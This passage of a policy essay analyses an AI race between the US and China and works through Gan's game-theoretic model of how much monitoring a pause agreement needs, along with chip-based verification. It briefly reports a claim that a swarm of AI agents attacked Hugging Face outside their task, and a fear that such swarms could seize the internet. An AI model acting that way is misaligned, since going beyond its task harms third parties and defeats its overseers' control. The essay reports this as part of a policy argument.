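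MAIM asks governments to leave data centres exposed, while these proposals ask governments to disperse and defend them. The disagreement is mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with discoveries taking years to turn into weapons and products. No single moment would then let one country dominate, and protecting one's own laboratories would be harmless. But if AI that develops better AI can turn a lead of months into a lead of years, a rival should fear a well-protected laboratory and would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack it.

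Wildeford and Delaney give further reasons to doubt a sudden monopoly. China could steal the leading model, and countries might be able to protect their nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate even against a superintelligent opponent. Both possibilities make winning less valuable and so reduce the pressure to race. But governments act on what they expect, and a mistaken belief in a winner-takes-all race would be about as dangerous as a correct one.

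Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, leave open whether sabotage threats are worth the danger. The threats could buy time for safety research, but they could also start a war, as could a race without them. They are more confident that racing is a bad choice unless the other side races too. They assign each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a country that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing. The ability to sabotage could support that trust, since a country that can stop a rival from cheating has less to fear from holding back.

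### What governments have said and done

By late 2026 the American government was encouraging the race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, collects the government's statements. An executive order of November 2025 described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to spot by satellite and would invite attack. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump about his appeal. Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

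This is weak evidence about whether a threat of sabotage would work, because it is not clear that anyone has made one. Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Some sabotage may be happening in secret. Secret sabotage might slow the target but could not deter it, because a government that blames its failed training runs on bad luck has no reason to change its plans.

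Neither government may believe the premise MAIM depends on, which is how Mazarr reads the evidence. In his reading, American officials think they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, see no approaching defeat and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no real race yet, since governments were spending little on frontier models and many of the best models were free to download. American policy has since moved closer to a race, at least in what officials say.

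Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side gains by looking reckless, which makes it hard to agree on red lines.

The idea of drawing a line at self-improving AI has nevertheless spread beyond American think tanks. In September 2026 *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, urged Trump and Xi to use their coming summit in Washington to impose strict containment rules on models that improve themselves and to set up joint warning systems. It noted that the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva and agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to control its missiles. Rules on self-improving models may be harder to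 agree on, since both governments may well want AI that can do its own research.

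## How much monitoring would an agreement to pause AI need?

Two governments that both fear a race could agree to hold back if each could tell whether the other was keeping its word. The most prominent recent call for restraint came from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take control of the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

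The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but does not want them to stop training models.

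Amodei thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It had some reason to object, since it would lose the chips whether or not it slowed down.

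At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead a regular dialogue. In November, Bessent said its next round would cover AI testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, gave the round's date as 27 November.

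Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). No written statement from the talks contained this promise (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump said on the same trip that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

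Unlike these understandings, a pause would limit how capable an AI system may become. Each government would then have to worry that the other was secretly continuing development.

### What a cheater would gain

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring two rivals would need and how long they would be willing to pay for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause.

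The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each can pause or break out, meaning it secretly continues developing AI. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one breaks out and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

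| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody finds out in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

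Monitoring gives the honest country a chance to restart its own programme before the cheater overtakes it. The time it has to do this is the response window. If monitors discover the breakout within the window, the honest country restarts, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. With a chance P of timely discovery, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2P

and honesty is worth 2.5, so P has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

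This is the deterrence condition again, with 3.2 as the value of acting, 2.2 as the sanction and 2.5 as the value of restraint. The cheater's loss of 2.2 comes entirely from the rival taking back the prize, not from a fine, so the response is closer to denial than to punishment.

Monitoring does not have to be very good to have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a violation in time. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, so the response window is 12 months. Monitors who would take 31 months on average to discover a violation have about a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within that window.

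### Deterred, but not prevented

Monitoring at the 32 per cent threshold makes cheating a bad enough bet that a government with exactly these payoffs would not try it. A country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so the figure does not measure safety.

A government with slightly different payoffs might cheat. If it privately values a successful breakout at 3.5, it takes a 40 per cent chance of discovery to deter it. It would therefore cheat under monitoring that offers 32 per cent, and would probably get away with it. Outsiders can't observe how much a government values control of advanced AI, so a careful negotiator would want the chance of discovery to be well above the estimated minimum.

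Monitoring above the minimum rate is expensive, however. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 times the monthly rate at which monitors would discover a violation. The minimum rate at the start of the pause, about 0.032 a month, costs each country 0.86. An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will pay more than 1.5. If both spent that maximum, monitors would have a 49 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would cost each country more than 5, over three times its gain from the agreement.

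So an agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter a breakout and costs each country less than that country gains from cooperating. At these prices, a negotiator who demanded near-certain detection would get no agreement.

Even an agreement that passes both tests can fail. If each government expects the other to cheat, cheating is the better choice for both, and Gan accepts that a race remains possible. Kluth describes a game called Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either one may abandon the hunt for a rabbit. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like that game by making trust reasonable, but the countries still have to start out trusting each other.

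### The clock

The follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap because it relies heavily on copying. In Gan's baseline, 81 per cent of its progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to depend on its own slower research.

That research speeds up during a pause because companies go on building data centres to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts a year into the pause therefore does research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. This shortens the response window, so monitors have to work faster to keep the same 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time.

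| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What the agreement is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Racing and paying for monitoring are equally good when the response window is 6.89 months long, which happens at month 18.9. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

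A fixed standard for inspectors would also fail. Suppose the treaty requires them to discover any violation within a year. That is just fast enough at the start, but a breakout that begins in month 12 overtakes the leader after 8.61 months. Inspectors who discover it in its tenth month would meet the standard but be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier date for restarting.

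The date of 18.9 months depends on numbers nobody has measured. The direction of change is more certain, because the window is shorter at month 24 than at the start in every variation Gan tries, except where it starts at zero.

### Making an agreement last longer

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, after which a 36-month pause would end before a new breakout could overtake the leader. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not sign.

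A slow response wastes part of the window. If the honest country needs a month to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. A country that signed the agreement would therefore want to keep its research teams and data centres ready, but its rival might find this hard to distinguish from preparation for a breakout.

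The growth of computing power matters about as much as the cost of monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would end at month 10.9. Nothing else shortens the window in Gan's model, so a treaty that also froze the number of AI chips would stop it from shrinking. That would be a much larger sacrifice, since the same chips serve ordinary customers. Abecassis's red line around chip factories has the same drawback.

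The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. Gan assumes the follower otherwise learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In a simulated 36-month pause, matching the leader's effort cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. This lowers the risk used in the payoffs from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, each country will pay more for monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

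Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, which may well be harder than counting chips. The benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mostly considers limits on the computing power used to train a model, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to discuss checking it directly. A government could also satisfy inspectors with safety research that taught it very little.

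Gan's model has no punishment beyond the return to a race, but we can add one. Suppose the cheater also loses 1 if monitors discover the breakout in time, perhaps through trade sanctions. Being discovered is then worth 0 instead of 1.0, so cheating is worth 3.2 − 3.2P, where P is the chance of discovery. The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating falls from 32 to about 22 per cent. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the countries could accept a response window as short as 4.4 months, and the agreement would hold until about month 30.

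The extra penalty helps the agreement about as much as halving the cost of monitoring. However, it works only if the cheater believes that the other country will impose it, even while that country is restarting its own AI programme and needs its trading partners. A deposit like the one Tan suggested for developers, but held by a neutral country, would be more credible. The weakness of any penalty is that 78 per cent of breakouts would succeed at the new threshold, and a government with a decisive lead could refuse to pay.

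### Rivals that are nearly equal

The baseline follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which is what a country with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would manage. A stronger follower closes the gap sooner because it depends less on copying. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not reach an agreement at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost.

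Aqib Zakaria's estimates of computing power put China between these cases. If China has a fifteenth of America's computing power, the square-root rule implies that its own research runs at about 26 per cent of American speed. That is close to a case in which Gan finds the agreement lasts until month 8. If China has a thirtieth, it would be nearer the baseline, and the agreement would last between month 8 and month 18.9.

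Export controls therefore help make a pause enforceable, even if they make it harder to negotiate. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens that time to 14.9 months, so protecting research secrets may help more than withholding chips. Both measures would also leave China behind for longer if the talks failed, as Chinese leaders presumably know.

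Two countries with equally capable AI have no response window in this sense, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead on the first day. They can still reach an agreement if a small lead is harmless. Gan finds that if a lead must equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If 6 months is enough, the countries never sign.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on how much control each country expects if they race. The baseline assumes half each. If the leader expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from keeping the agreement and more from breaking it, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. American officials who boast about their lead, even if they are right about it, give China more reason to cheat.

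### Too much danger, or too little

The honest country's threat to restart has to be credible. In the baseline it is, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But if a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and waiting would be worth at least 0 even if one reckless country were as dangerous as two. A government that discovered a breakout would then prefer to do nothing, and because its rival would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout.

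Gan finds this problem when using the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, but the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, so the two countries would have to get through the first six months without that deterrent. The response window keeps shrinking, so at the baseline cost the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

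If the danger is too small, countries gain little from the agreement. With a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, each country gains so little that, at the baseline cost, they can sustain cooperation only for the first few days. A pause enforced by the threat of resuming the race therefore suits a middle range of danger, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by more than the width of that range. Penalties that do not increase the chance of catastrophe, such as a forfeited deposit, would be more useful when the danger is high.

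Gan's estimates of how much a pause reduces risk also depend on what happens after one country builds AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If this first AI ends the danger from the other country's AI, a mutual 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the other country keeps developing its own, the chance is 79 per cent even with the pause, which would accomplish little unless the countries also agreed on what to do when it ended.

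### Numbers that Gan had to choose

No evidence shows how much controlling advanced AI is worth, and Gan does not claim to have any. If the value is 8 instead of 4, the four payoffs become 6.4, 4.3, 2.2 and 0.6. The required chance of discovery rises from 32 to 50 per cent, and the agreement ends at about month 11. A government that believed superintelligence would bring permanent dominance might set the value far above 8.

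The model may also exaggerate what a breakout achieves. Gan counts the follower as having won once it passes the point where the leader stopped. But even if the leader did nothing for the whole 36 months and then restarted on schedule, it would still finish first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. A government that doubted the follower could do this would need less monitoring to feel safe.

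Gan assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, which makes the agreement look easier to sustain. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistaken report restarts the race when both countries have complied. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35, and the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises to 39 per cent. Each country also gains less from the agreement, so it will pay less for monitoring. With these numbers the agreement would end before month 12. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could help, since a government that can ask about a suspicious report may not have to act on it immediately.

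The cost of monitoring might also change. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that any policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce the rules. The better algorithms that would make sabotage harder would also make a secret project easier to hide. Gan's clock includes the growing number of chips but not the growing difficulty of finding them.

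### Inspections that expose secrets

Gan's cost of monitoring includes only the resources used for monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also endanger the country that allows them. A full list of a country's data centres, for instance, would show a rival what to sabotage under MAIM. Inspectors who examined training records might learn how to build a better model.

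Gan's numbers leave little room for losses from exposed secrets. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and monitoring costs it 0.86 at the start, which leaves 0.64. If a government expects inspections to expose secrets worth more than that, it will not sign. If it expects to lose 0.4, it will sign, but will want to leave at around month 9 instead of month 18.9. Leaks could also shorten the response window, since a follower that learned the leader's methods would catch up sooner.

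*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that states may be able to agree only if they can check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that being able to check is not enough, because the country being checked must also find the checks tolerable. The country leading in AI probably has more secrets to lose, while the follower may worry more about an attack on its smaller number of data centres.

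### Monitoring built into chips

The chips themselves could do some of the monitoring. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a small extra processor attached to each AI chip that could make claims outsiders can verify about what the chip has done or will do. In principle, a government could confirm that a rival's chips had not been used in a forbidden training run without seeing what they had been used for. That would make monitoring cheaper and expose fewer secrets.

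Aarne and Petrie include their own model of whether an international agreement of this kind could be stable, and conclude that it could be under reasonable assumptions. They compare agreements that only verify what countries do with agreements in which the chips also enforce a set of rules. Gan's game covers verification alone, but its payoffs can show why enforcement would help. Suppose the chips block half of all breakouts. A blocked cheater has paid 0.8 for development and gained nothing, which leaves it with 1.9 instead of 2.5. Monitors would then need less than a 5 per cent chance of discovering the other breakouts in time, compared with 32 per cent when the chips enforce nothing. (This calculation appears in neither paper.)

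Both governments would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security chips are probably not secure enough, and that a suspicious government would worry about hidden weaknesses in any design that came from its rival. People have long speculated that the American National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. The two governments could design the device together and justify each choice to each other. Or each could build its own processor, and both would be attached to every chip, which would lock if the two processors gave different results.

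They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each side stay on site, that testing centres receive chips at random, and that an international body examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a government slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. About 380 compromised devices would give Gan's 32 per cent, and a secret project to build a leading model would need far more than that. But stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which the sampling would almost certainly miss.

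None of this covers existing chips, which do not have the device. Inspectors would have to register them and make sure nobody moved them to a secret data centre. If total computing power kept doubling every six months and every new chip carried the device, the old chips would provide only a sixteenth of that power after two years, but their number would not have fallen.
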